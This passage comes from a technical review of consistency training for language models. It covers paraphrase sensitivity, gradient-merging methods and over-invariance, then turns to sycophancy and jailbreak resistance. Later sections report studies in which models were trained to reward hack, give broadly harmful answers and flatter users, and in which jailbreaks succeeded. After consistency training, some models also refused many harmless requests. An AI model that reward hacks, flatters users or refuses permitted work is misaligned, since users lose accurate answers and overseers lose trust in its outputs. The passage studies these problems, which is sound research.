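| Template B | 5 | 4 | −3 | 2 | 1 |
| Template C | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −4 |
| Average | 5.33 | 3 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |

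The templates' gradients differ in direction on weights 3, 4 and 5, which are 60% of the weights. But they all make large changes to weight 1 in the same direction. These changes count for more in the cosine similarity, which averages 0.55 over the three pairs of templates. Averaging the gradients still cancels the opposing changes to weights 3 and 5 completely, and the averaged gradient is 16% shorter than the typical template's gradient. In the real models, it was 18–20% shorter.

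The 57–64% figure sounds worse than it is, because a weight counts as conflicted even if only one template pushes it in the opposite direction from the rest. If five templates pushed up or down at random, about 94% of the weights would show a conflict. A rate of 60% would result if each template independently went against the shared direction only about one time in six. The count also ignores the size of each push.

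Ordinary training also averages over different questions in the same template, but neither the paper nor the thesis reports how much those questions conflict. Without that control, it is unclear whether varied wordings create unusually severe conflict. The scores are also mixed, because putting all templates together did nearly as well as the best schedule in the paper.

The conflict was strongest in the early layers. In the attention part of Llama-3.1-8B, the share of parameters in conflict fell from 81% in the first layer to 57% in the last, while the average cosine similarity rose from 0.35 to 0.60. Sadrieh suggests that later layers depend less on the prompt's surface form. This fits the earlier X-ray study, in which LoRA reduced paraphrase sensitivity most when it changed the early layers.

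### Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE

Sadrieh designed Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE to keep conflicting gradients from cancelling out, adapting them from methods for merging separately trained models. In the invented example, the three steps of Prompt-TIES work out as follows:

1. Discarding the smallest 20% of each gradient removes template A's −1 on weight 4, B's 1 on weight 5 and C's 1 on weight 3.
2. The remaining entries add up to 16, 9, −1, 5 and −1, so weights 3 and 5 should go down and the others up.
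3. Averaging only the entries that point in the chosen direction gives 5.33, 3, −3, 2.5 and −4.

The optimiser then uses this merged gradient instead of the plain average. Weight 5 changes by −4 even though two of the three templates pushed it up, so the result isn't a compromise between the templates.

Prompt-DARE discards entries at random and multiplies the rest by 1.25 to keep each entry's expected value the same. If it dropped only template C's entry for weight 5, the other templates' entries for that weight would become 3.75 and 1.25, and the merged change would be 2.5 instead of −4.

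On the small models, both methods nearly halved conditional local variance compared with plain averaging on the same batches. On Llama, Prompt-DARE lowered the average accuracy score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.4 for Prompt-TIES. Both methods used the same learning rates as plain averaging, so the comparison is fairly well controlled. However, Sadrieh tested only the complete procedures, so it's unclear how much of the effect came from trimming and how much from choosing a direction.

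Prompt-TIES's reduction shrinks from 44% to 25% on Llama and from 50% to 35% on Qwen when the measure includes only questions that the model answers perfectly under at least one template. The looser threshold of 0.375 also includes questions that earned at most partial credit under any template, because a wrong answer shared words with the right one or a right answer contained extra words. The benefit also nearly vanished when the models ranked answer options, so part of it may come from more uniform phrasing of answers rather than more consistent choices.

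On the 8B models, which used LoRA, the methods no longer performed best. On Llama-3.1-8B, Prompt-TIES had a lower variance than plain averaging, 0.026 against 0.034, but PPCL's was lower still, at 0.022. On Qwen3-8B, Prompt-TIES and plain averaging both had a variance of about 0.034. The gradients of Llama-3.1-8B conflicted about as much as those of the 1B model, so a lack of conflict doesn't explain the weaker result.

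Sadrieh suspects that LoRA is the cause. LoRA represents each weight change as a product of two small matrices, and many different pairs of matrices give the same product. Agreement between templates on one entry of a small matrix therefore doesn't guarantee agreement on the change to the model. He cites KnOTS, which aligns separately trained LoRA updates before merging them. The comparison is imperfect because his templates share the same LoRA matrices at each step, while separately trained models don't.

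Model size is an equally plausible explanation. The 8B models had much less variance to remove, between 0.022 and 0.038 under every method, compared with 0.10 to 0.15 for the small models without gradient merging. Only the large models used LoRA, so the experiment can't separate the effect of LoRA from that of size. Training a small model with LoRA, or all the weights of an 8B model, would help separate them.

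### Could tuning or larger models rescue the losses?

Better tuning might improve PPCL and CoIN, since neither the paper nor the thesis tuned them much beyond the learning rate. Qiang and colleagues recommend adjusting PPCL's loss weights for each new setting. The learning rate search may also have been too narrow, because PPCL's best rate was at the edge of the tested range on three of the four models.

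Under-tuning is most plausible for PPCL on Qwen3-0.6B. The search chose the lowest available rate, and the model did worse than with plain training even on familiar tasks, which may mean it hadn't learned them as fully. However, varying the weight of PPCL's consistency term between 0.1 and 10 made little difference to that model's average score.

Sadrieh and Štefánik argue that under-tuning can't be the only explanation, because both losses changed the quantities they penalise. The argument is strong for CoIN, which produced a very large separation after the answer, but weaker for PPCL, which barely lowered divergence on the Llama models and didn't lower it on Qwen3-0.6B. Even where a loss reaches its target, different settings might balance that target and accuracy better.

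The same caution applies to Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE. Sadrieh cites two large studies from 2022, by Kurin and colleagues and by Xin and colleagues, which found that ordinary training matched special methods for combining gradients from different tasks once researchers tuned the baselines properly. He therefore compared Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE with several baselines, but he took the two methods' learning rates from searches run for other methods and didn't tune the share of entries to discard.

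The original studies probably reported more favourable results because they tested on tasks from training. Model size is a less likely reason, since both studies used models with about 7 billion parameters, close to the larger ones here. The added losses might still work better in models well above 8 billion parameters, although CoIN fell behind cross-entropy at 14 and 72 billion in Yang and colleagues' comparison. Other consistency methods may also behave differently. For example, Flip-Flop Consistency, which these diagnostics don't cover, improved results on unseen prompt formats.

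## What do these methods cost, and can a model become too insensitive?

The compute a training method needs depends mainly on how often the model processes each example. A forward pass computes the model's output. A backward pass computes the gradients and takes about twice as much arithmetic. The table gives the number of each pass for one question, with five wordings ($K=5$) or an inner loop of five steps ($T=5$).

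| Training on one question | Forward passes | Backward passes | Relative cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One wording, fixed or drawn at random | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five wordings, cross-entropy | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Five wordings, pairwise consistency loss | 5 | 5 | 5, plus 10 comparisons |
| Five wordings, matched to a reference hidden state | 6 | 5 | 5.3 |
| One wording, five-step inner loop | 6 | 6 | 6 |
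| Five wordings, each with a five-step inner loop | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons in a pairwise loss add very little computation because they reuse probabilities from the forward passes. In an 8-billion-parameter model, a forward pass takes about 16 billion operations per token, while the ten divergences between five wordings take roughly ten million with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Memory is a bigger concern, since a pairwise loss needs the outputs for all five wordings at once. Sadrieh's gradient merging needs a separate gradient for every template, so five templates take five times the gradient memory, and he had to split the gradients across processors.

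The figure of 6 for the inner loop is somewhat high, because the inner steps don't need gradients for the weights and only the layers after the perturbation have to run again. Fu and Barez need one more forward pass to find the loss without the perturbation, but they run the loop on only some of the examples. If they ran it on half of them, the average compute by this count would be about 3.7.

These methods take a moderate amount of compute for small models. Sadrieh's multi-template runs each took six to ten hours, on one H100 processor for the small models and four for the 8B models.

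### When training pays for itself

Voting over several wordings needs no training but adds work to every query. Suppose a developer has $n$ training questions, and queries are about as long as training examples. Counted in forward passes, training on $K$ wordings instead of one costs an extra $3(K-1)$ per question, and voting over $K$ wordings costs an extra $K-1$ per query. The two costs are equal after

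$$Q=\frac{3n(K-1)}{K-1}=3n$$

queries. The number of wordings cancels out. With 10,000 training questions and five wordings, the break-even point is 30,000 queries, when each approach has used 120,000 extra forward passes. If the developer would not otherwise have fine-tuned the model at all, the whole cost of training counts, and the figure rises to 37,500.

Counting the work of writing and checking paraphrases lowers the break-even point, because training requires them once while voting requires them for every query. If this work takes two forward passes per paraphrase, the break-even point falls to about 16,700 queries. A prompt with four solved examples also adds work to every query, though a server can store and reuse its computations for the examples. The break-even calculation assumes that training and voting work equally well, which no study has established.

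Some run-time remedies add so little compute per query that their total may never reach that of training. Sadanandan and Behzadan switched off a single feature at layer 17 of MedGemma-4B, the X-ray model, for every question. This slowed the model by less than 2%. The share of changed answers fell from 15.6% to 10.8%, and accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.9%. Rewriting every question in one fixed form, "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?", gave 12.4% changed answers and 77.6% accuracy. If switching off the feature adds 0.02 forward passes per query, it would take six million queries to use as much compute as training on five wordings of 10,000 questions.

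### False paraphrases

Besides wasting computation, a wrong paraphrase can change the task. In HellaSwag, the model chooses how a passage continues, but one template had it identify the passage's topic instead. Sadrieh used HellaSwag only for testing, and he removed the template because topic classification was one of the training tasks.

If such a template got into the training data, the damage would depend on the loss. Cross-entropy with the topic as the target would teach the model a second task. If the training program instead copied the target from the original template, the model would learn to give an ending when asked for a topic. A consistency loss would penalize the difference between the two answers, even if both were correct.

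Sadanandan and Behzadan give "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Can a pneumothorax be ruled out?" as an example of a false equivalence. Both questions concern the same finding, but a consistent reader gives them opposite answers. Suppose a model correctly gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for the first question and 0.1 for the second. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two answer distributions is 0.368, more than half its maximum. It reaches zero only when both questions get the same probabilities, so training to reduce it would make at least one answer worse.

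GPT-4 often made mistakes of this kind when it wrote paraphrases for their benchmark. The judge, GPT-5-mini, rejected 93.3% of the paraphrases that used a negation pattern. The exact rate is doubtful, because the filtered benchmark still lists 16,714 such paraphrases. At that rejection rate, GPT-4 would have had to write more negation paraphrases than the total number it wrote of all kinds. Another automatic judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, disagreed with GPT-5-mini on 42 of 500 pairs, or about 8%.

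There are arguments that training on incorrect paraphrases harms a model, but the harm has not been measured. Nobody seems to have compared a model trained on checked paraphrases with one trained on the same set with known errors.

### When the answer should change

Even if every training paraphrase preserves the meaning, a model that learns to ignore wording may also ignore changes that matter. Adding "not", changing a dose from 5 to 50 milligrams or replacing "at least" with "at most" can change the correct answer. A model that keeps its old answer when the correct one has changed is *over-invariant*. In the extreme case, it gives the same answer to every question, but a model can also miss just a few kinds of edit and still do well on ordinary tests.

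The number of words an edit changes is a poor measure of how much it changes the meaning. *Invariant Atoms* (2026), a study of how hidden states represent meaning, includes the request "Describe the hunting behavior of domestic cats". Replacing "hunting" with "sleeping" changes one word but makes it a different request, while a faithful paraphrase might change every word except "cats".

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that any method that defines robustness by distance faces a trade-off because of this mismatch. They call a distance aligned with the correct labels if every input with the same label as $x$ is closer to $x$ than any input with a different label. Suppose instead that a change of meaning lies at distance 1 from a request and a faithful paraphrase at distance 8. Training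 for robustness within a radius of 0.5 leaves the paraphrase unprotected, while any radius large enough to protect it also trains the model to ignore the change of meaning. Tramèr and colleagues also proved that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the task, because anyone who had one could label a new input by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

They tested the trade-off by altering images of handwritten digits so that people would read a different digit. They asked 40 people to label the altered images and kept those whose label had changed. When the alteration affected only a few pixels, an undefended model agreed with the new labels 80% of the time, and five models trained for robustness agreed 27% to 58% of the time. Another model came with a mathematical guarantee of 87% accuracy when every pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof was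 correct, but it assumed that the original label still applied, and the model agreed with people on only 12% of 50 images altered by hand within that limit.

A model that is too insensitive can still do well on standard tests, because the data contain few examples in which a small change alters the label. Tramèr and colleagues found that training on rotated and shifted digits helped, but models trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended one.

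For language models, the argument applies most directly to SMART and similar methods, which make the model stable within a fixed distance of each input. LAP instead limits the change in loss, which is no better a guide to meaning than distance is. Training on real paraphrases avoids the forced trade-off because it groups inputs by meaning, and a model could in principle answer consistently across all paraphrases while still responding to every real change in meaning.

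The remaining risk comes from generalisation. If every pair of similar prompts in training has the same answer, a model can learn to ignore small differences altogether, and nothing in the loss discourages this. *reWordBench* (2025) shows that learned invariance can spread. It trains reward models, which score a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, to match a reference score $s$ and to give a paraphrase $\tilde y$ of the response a similar score:

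$$\big(R(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde y)\big)^2.$$

The models also became more robust to kinds of rewriting that were not in the training data. This is useful when the rewriting preserves meaning, but the models could also become less sensitive to edits that change it.

### Tests with small changes of meaning

A test for over-invariance needs pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different correct answers. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests both invariance to paraphrase and sensitivity to changes in meaning, in models that score how well a caption fits an image. Paraphrasing the caption should barely change the score, while changing an object, a colour or a number should lower it.

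In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) give the most direct evidence that robustness training can cause over-invariance in text. They fine-tuned BERT and the related model RoBERTa to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They then attacked the models by swapping words for synonyms, which should not change the answer, or by swapping one word for its antonym, which usually should. The table shows how often each attack succeeded, so lower is better. A2T and SAFER train against synonym swaps only.

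| Training | BERT, synonyms | BERT, antonyms | RoBERTa, synonyms | RoBERTa, antonyms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| Balanced (triplet loss) | 25.7% | 34.3% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER gave the best protection against synonyms but made both models miss more antonyms. A2T gave weaker protection and had almost no effect on antonyms, so the side effect isn't inevitable. Chen's own balanced method pulls synonym versions towards the original and pushes antonym versions away, much as CoIN uses hard negatives. It cut antonym failures by about 40% while keeping part of the protection against synonyms.

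Some of SAFER's harm may come from treating words with different meanings as synonyms. Its synonyms were words with similar GloVe vectors, and antonyms often have similar vectors too. The absolute failure rates for antonyms are also overstated, since an antonym does not always change the correct answer.

Current language models are too insensitive to changes in meaning, even without robustness training. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The eight models they tested gave the same answer as before 37% to 71% of the time, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 40%. Few users would ask such questions, but their meaning is clear.

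*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tests more natural negations. When questions used "does it not follow" to ask whether a conclusion fails to follow, 21 of 29 models scored at least 10 points lower than with other negated forms. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 dropped by 60 points or more. The phrasing is ambiguous in everyday English, where people often ask "Does it not follow?" expecting a "yes", so part of the drop may come from models reading the question differently.

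Training on a single fact can produce the same failure. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) examines methods that change a model's weights to insert one fact, such as that the actress Danielle Darrieux's native language is English. The edited models were also very confident in "English" when completing a sentence about what her native language is *not*.

None of these recent studies tests a language model on minimal meaning-changing edits before and after paraphrase training, so it is unknown whether such training makes modern models more over-invariant. Li's robot controller rarely succeeded at its usual task when told to do a different one, which is mildly reassuring, but a different task is a much larger change than an added "not".

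The X-ray model is also worth checking because switching off its layer 17 feature removes a signal that separates questions with opposite answers. In their LoRA study, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that this feature averaged about 345 on four questions about the presence of a finding and exactly 0 on four questions about ruling it out. They report results with the feature off for paraphrases and swapped images, but not for questions about ruling a finding out. The evidence that the feature separates these questions comes from one image, and their benchmark paper interprets the same feature as a response to formal language.

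Training can also increase sensitivity where it should exist. Yoon and colleagues start with the scores $z$ that a frozen copy of the model gives to possible next tokens, and exaggerate the change that the negation causes:

$$\tilde z=z(x)+\beta\big[z(x^{\text{neg}})-z(x)\big],\qquad\beta\ge1.$$

Yoon and colleagues choose $\beta$ so that another answer becomes more probable than the original, by a larger margin when the model was more confident, and train the model on the resulting probabilities. A separate term keeps answers to the original questions stable. In Gemma 3 12B, this training raised the share of answers that changed under negation from 58% to 97% on the training dataset's test questions and from 47% to 85% on five other datasets. The average score on four general tests fell from 78.0% to 77.7%. A developer could combine this training with a consistency loss on paraphrases, though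 Yoon and colleagues did not test the combination.

### Does robustness have to lower accuracy?

The classic argument that robustness reduces accuracy on unaltered data comes from image classification. In 2019, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues described a task with one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature gives the right answer 95% of the time, and there are 100 independent weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +0.3 for one class and −0.3 for the other. Each weak feature is right only 62% of the time, but their average is right 99.9% of the time. An adversary who can shift every feature by 0.6 can reverse the weak features' averages, which reduces the accuracy of a model that relies on them to 0.1%. A robust model has to rely on the strong feature, so its accuracy on unaltered data is 95% instead of 99.9%.

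TRADES, a training method from the same year by Hongyang Zhang and colleagues, makes the balance between stable and correct answers adjustable. Like SMART, it adds a consistency loss between each input and the worst perturbation nearby. A larger weight on that loss favours stability over correctness.

Tsipras's argument applies to paraphrases only if the wording itself helps predict the answer. For example, if doctors use formal language mostly when they suspect disease, a model can gain accuracy from the formality of a question, and it loses that advantage when it learns to ignore wording. If the wording $W$ carries no information about the answer $Y$ beyond the meaning $M$, then

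$$P(Y\mid M,W)=P(Y\mid M),$$

and the best possible model loses nothing by ignoring it. Real models can still lose accuracy through limited capacity, bad paraphrases or a poorly chosen weight.

Training on varied templates raised the accuracy of Sadrieh's small models, while swarm distillation lowered the quality of Llama-2's answers. These results don't suggest a fixed trade-off between accuracy and robustness to paraphrases.

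### Confidence and variety

A model is well calibrated if its answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, studied guard models, which estimate the probability that a chatbot's response is safe. One model gave 0.98 to "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" but 0.41 to "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." Pinneri and Louizos trained six guard models, without human labels, to give similar scores to all the paraphrases of a response. This training reduced expected calibration error by up to 40%.

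Training towards the average score across paraphrases made labels more stable, but partly by pushing scores towards "safe", and accuracy fell by about 1% in relative terms. Pinneri and Louizos instead choose a target based on how the scores are distributed. If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, they use the 25th percentile; if a few score much lower, they use the 75th. Otherwise they use a percentile slightly below the median, such as the 40th. For scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, their target would be 0.8, while the average is 0.56. Training towards their target raised accuracy by 2–3% in relative terms.

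The improvement in calibration may not carry over to chatbots, since guard models only choose between two labels. Other training targets could make calibration worse. For example, if the majority answer is right for 84% of questions and training raises its probability to 1, the calibration error is 0.16. Sadanandan and Behzadan did not measure calibration in the X-ray models.

Claims about how consistency training affects variety rest mostly on argument. Suppose a request has four equally good answers and the model gives each a probability of 0.25 under every wording. A divergence loss is already zero, so it doesn't reduce the variety. But two sampled answers match only 25% of the time, so a reward for agreement pushes the model to drop three of the four. This may be what the developer wants for a factual question, but it removes useful variety when a user asks for story ideas.

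Yoon and colleagues measured a related loss of variety in ordinary fine-tuning. They defined diversity as the share of answers other than the most common one, within each type of answer. When they fine-tuned Gemma on chosen answers to negated questions, the model learned to repeat the same few alternatives. Diversity fell from 90.9% to 8.0% on the training dataset's test questions and from 80.1% to 39.1% on the other datasets. Training on the exaggerated scores kept diversity at 86.5% and 76.3%, respectively. A target that preserves several possible answers can therefore prevent much of the loss, but nobody seems to have measured this for consistency training on paraphrases.

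## Can consistency training remove or entrench bad behaviour?

Consistency training also works on prompts that differ in more than phrasing. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, give the example of a user who writes "I like answer A, but what do you think?" before asking what 2 + 2 is, where option A is 5 and option B is 4. The correct answer is B with or without the user's opinion, so a model that switches to A when the opinion is added is sycophantic.

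Pres and colleagues treat this as the same kind of failure as paraphrase sensitivity, except that the prompts differ by an added cue that the model should ignore.

Choosing a training target is easier with cues than with paraphrases. There is no reason to prefer the answer to one paraphrase over another, so a developer without correct answers has to use something like a majority vote. When a cue is added to a prompt, the original (the *clean* prompt) is a natural reference, and the model's own answer to it can be the target for the altered prompt.

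### Training on the clean answer

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) does this in two steps. The initial model, with weights $\theta_0$, samples an answer $y$ to the clean prompt $x$. Supervised fine-tuning then makes that answer more probable after the altered prompt $x'$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{BCT}}=-\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x'),\qquad y\sim\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x).$$

Averaged over sampled answers, this loss is a constant plus the KL divergence from the initial model's clean distribution to the trained model's distribution on the altered prompt. The main danger is that minimising it reproduces the initial model's clean behaviour, including its faults. If a model picks a certain wrong answer 10% of the time on its own and 50% of the time when the user suggests it, perfect training lowers the 50% to 10% and no further. If the clean rate were 80%, the same training would raise the 50%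 to 80%. Collapse to a constant answer is a lesser danger, because the targets come from a fixed model and differ between questions.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the method with GPT-3.5-Turbo. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the model often wrote out reasoning for that answer without mentioning the suggestion. The researchers trained it on 10,000 prompts in which the user suggested a randomly chosen option, so some suggestions were correct and the model couldn't succeed by rejecting them all. They trained a control model on its own answers to prompts without suggestions.

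The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model picked a particular wrong answer because of the cue. For "Are you sure?" and option order, it shows the share of answers that changed.

| Cue | Before | Self-training control | BCT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
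| Flawed argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Options in a different order | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

BCT reduced the effect of the cue it was trained on by 86% and the effect of other cues by 37% on average, although about a third of that 37% reduction also appeared in the control. BCT did no better than the control on option order, which adds no text for the model to ignore.

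The benefit didn't extend to paraphrases. Chua and colleagues worded each of 600 questions in ten ways and measured the entropy of the answers to each question. It averaged 1.01 bits before training, about the same as an even split between two answers, and 1.10 bits after both BCT and the control training. GPT-4 scored 0.76 bits, so there was room to improve. These results only partly support the conjecture by Pres and colleagues that training on one form of consistency improves others, because learning to resist one cue helped with other cues but not with rewording.

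### Matching hidden states to the clean prompt

Irpan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared BCT with a new method, activation consistency training (ACT), which matches hidden states instead of answers. They first checked that matching could work at all. In Gemma 2 2B, they overwrote the hidden states for the altered prompt with those for the clean one. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Replacing the states at only one layer gave 65%. ACT trains the model to produce the clean states itself:

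$$\mathcal L_{\text{ACT}}=\operatorname*{mean}_{t,\,\ell}\;\big\|h_\theta^{t,\ell}(x')-\mathrm{sg}\big(h_{\theta_0}^{t,\ell}(x)\big)\big\|^2,$$

where $h^{t,\ell}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and sg marks the stopped gradient. The average covers only the tokens that end both prompts, because matching every position made training unstable. In the arithmetic example, these are the tokens of the question itself. Like CREME, which also aligns prompts at their ends, ACT is therefore poorly suited to free paraphrases.

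The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user, then its accuracy without suggestions, both measured on MMLU. "Old answers" means fine-tuning on targets that GPT-3.5-Turbo had written for the earlier study.

| Model | Before | Old answers | ACT | BCT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% / 61.0% | 61.8% / 52.8% | 64.0% / 58.6% | 61.7% / 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% / 76.9% | 70.3% / 77.3% | 82.4% / 77.7% | 80.0% / 78.7% |
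| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% / 65.9% | 64.0% / 65.3% | 73.3% / 66.5% | 74.0% / 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% / 81.4% | 73.0% / 79.7% | 80.1% / 83.3% | 79.5% / 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% / 90.3% | 81.4% / 66.4% | 86.7% / 87.8% | 89.2% / 89.1% |

Both methods improved the Gemma models by 10 to 15 points with little loss of accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve, and ACT's improvement there is within the margin of error. Training on the old answers lowered Gemini's accuracy by 24 points, which is a good reason to take targets from the model being trained.

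The two methods also change the model in different ways. During BCT on Gemma 3 4B, the hidden states for the clean and altered prompts moved further apart even as the answers came to agree. ACT barely lowered BCT's loss. Answers can evidently agree without similar hidden states. Sadrieh also found that making hidden states more similar doesn't necessarily improve answers.

Irpan and colleagues also trained on harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training. They kept only requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered when disguised, so every target was a refusal. BCT cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, and ACT cut it to 52.2%. But BCT made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked dangerous. The share it answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9% on one small test and from 98.1% to 73.1% on another.

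This is a form of over-invariance, and Chua's experiment contains a milder case. After BCT, accuracy on tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistakes fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) raises the concern that a model may stop following cues without learning which ones it should follow.

### Matching other parts of the model

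*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added two more targets. One method uses cosine distance to match the activations inside each feed-forward (MLP) block. The other uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to match attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The table gives averages over five open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters. The middle columns show how much of the original effect of a user's suggestion remained. The last column comes from a separate test of agreement with users' opinions, where 50% means no sycophancy.

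| What the training matches | Effect left, new questions | Effect left, MMLU | Agreement with opinions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Answers (BCT) | 78% | 95% | 78% |
| Hidden states (ACT) | 4% | 3% | 80% |
| MLP activations | 19% | 10% | 84% |
| Attention weights | 2% | 9% | 84% |

Matching internal states nearly eliminated the effect of suggestions in multiple-choice questions, but the models still mostly agreed with users' opinions. BCT did much worse in Gautam and colleagues' experiments than in Irpan and colleagues' comparison, where it was about level with ACT. Gautam and colleagues found that BCT reduced the effect of suggestions on MMLU only from 45.1 to 41.3 points on Gemma 3 27B. They trained small LoRA matrices, while Irpan and colleagues trained the attention weights directly and tuned the learning rate for each method. Either difference could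 matter, so the ranking of the methods is not settled.

Matching internal states failed on long conversations. Gemma 3 27B answered a request, and a user then rejected its answers for 20 turns without giving a reason. By the last turn, a judge model rated 62.4% of replies to everyday requests as highly distressed in tone. BCT, with calm answers as targets, lowered this share to zero, but ACT raised it to 89.6%, MLP matching to 88.8% and attention matching to 84.8%. Ordinary instruction tuning also raised it, to 78.4%, so the matching losses probably caused only part of the increase.

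Gautam and colleagues attribute the failure to most positions in the altered prompt having no suitable clean counterpart to match. The altered prompt contains hundreds of tokens of earlier replies and rejections, while the clean prompt contains only the question. BCT needs only a good final answer. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) relaxes the requirement further, requiring only that a behaviour occur equally often with and without the cue.

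BCT also had side effects. The researchers tested the model trained for calm replies by giving it facts about a notorious person, which can lead a model to imitate that person. BCT raised the model's average safety score from 52.6 to 62.5 out of 100 when the facts came before the question, but lowered it from 77.8 to 48.0 when they came after. Testing only one layout would therefore have led a developer to the wrong conclusion.

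The paper also reports that this BCT training changed how often the model refused harmful requests, but it contradicts itself about the direction. It describes the figures, 0.49 before training and 0.87 after, as refusal rates in one place and attack success rates in another.

### Models trained to misbehave

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when the model already has a fault. At the UK AI Security Institute, they fine-tuned seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways:

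- **Reward hacking:** exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.
- **Emergent misalignment:** giving harmful answers on many subjects after training on risky financial advice.
- **Spurious correlation:** rating a restaurant review as positive because it mentions ambience.
- **Sycophancy:** confirming a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors.

They then applied seven consistency methods in 602 runs. Five fine-tune the model on new answers it writes to held-out prompts. The other two are BCT and ACT. The table shows the average percentage-point change in how often the fault occurred, for models of up to 20 billion parameters. The top row is a control in which the model trains on a single greedy answer per prompt, with no consistency method.

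| Training target | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy self-training (control) | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |
| Most confident of three answers | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Best of three decoding methods | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Answers that agree across formats | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Answers the model has revised | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
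| Answers with the model's own score attached | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |

ACT cut reward hacking by 55.2 points, more than any other method, but it also raised sycophancy the most, by 18.8 points. Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking is brittle because it takes many different forms, while sycophancy follows a stable pattern of praise and agreement that persists when the prompt changes.

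Some of the largest effects may instead reflect damaged models. After ACT and BCT, the models averaged 28% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. A model that can no longer do a task also can't exploit the way it is scored. In the same table, models trained with the other five methods averaged 52–53%, but Mistral-7B scored 25% in another breakdown of those runs, so the damage may have more than one source. The sycophancy judge could only choose between "agreed" and "corrected", so it had no category for a garbled reply.

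The greedy control lowered reward hacking more than three of the five answer-writing methods and left sycophancy almost unchanged. Africa and Mani conclude that training on the model's own output explains much of the drop in reward hacking, while scoring, selecting or revising answers increases sycophancy. The evidence for the effect on sycophancy is weaker, because only the method that requires agreement across formats raised it significantly in paired comparisons with the control (by 7.2 points, $p=0.042$). The control also differed from most of the other methods in using greedy decoding instead of sampling.

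The five answer-writing methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. The average increase over all five smaller models was 4.2 points, nearly all of it from the base Llama model. The other three models averaged about half a point. Two of those three, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, appear to be base models too, so the Llama pair is weak evidence that instruction tuning protects models in general.

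Results for small models may not hold for large ones. In ten runs at 70 billion parameters, the answer-writing methods raised reward hacking every time, by 23 points on average.

### When selection amplifies a fault

Africa and Mani also prove conditions under which picking the highest-scoring of several answers can make a fault more or less common. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ shows the fault. If $\eta(s)$ never falls as $s$ rises, the fault never becomes less common when the best answer is picked from a larger number $k$ of independent answers. If $\eta(s)$ never rises with $s$, the fault never becomes more common as $k$ grows.

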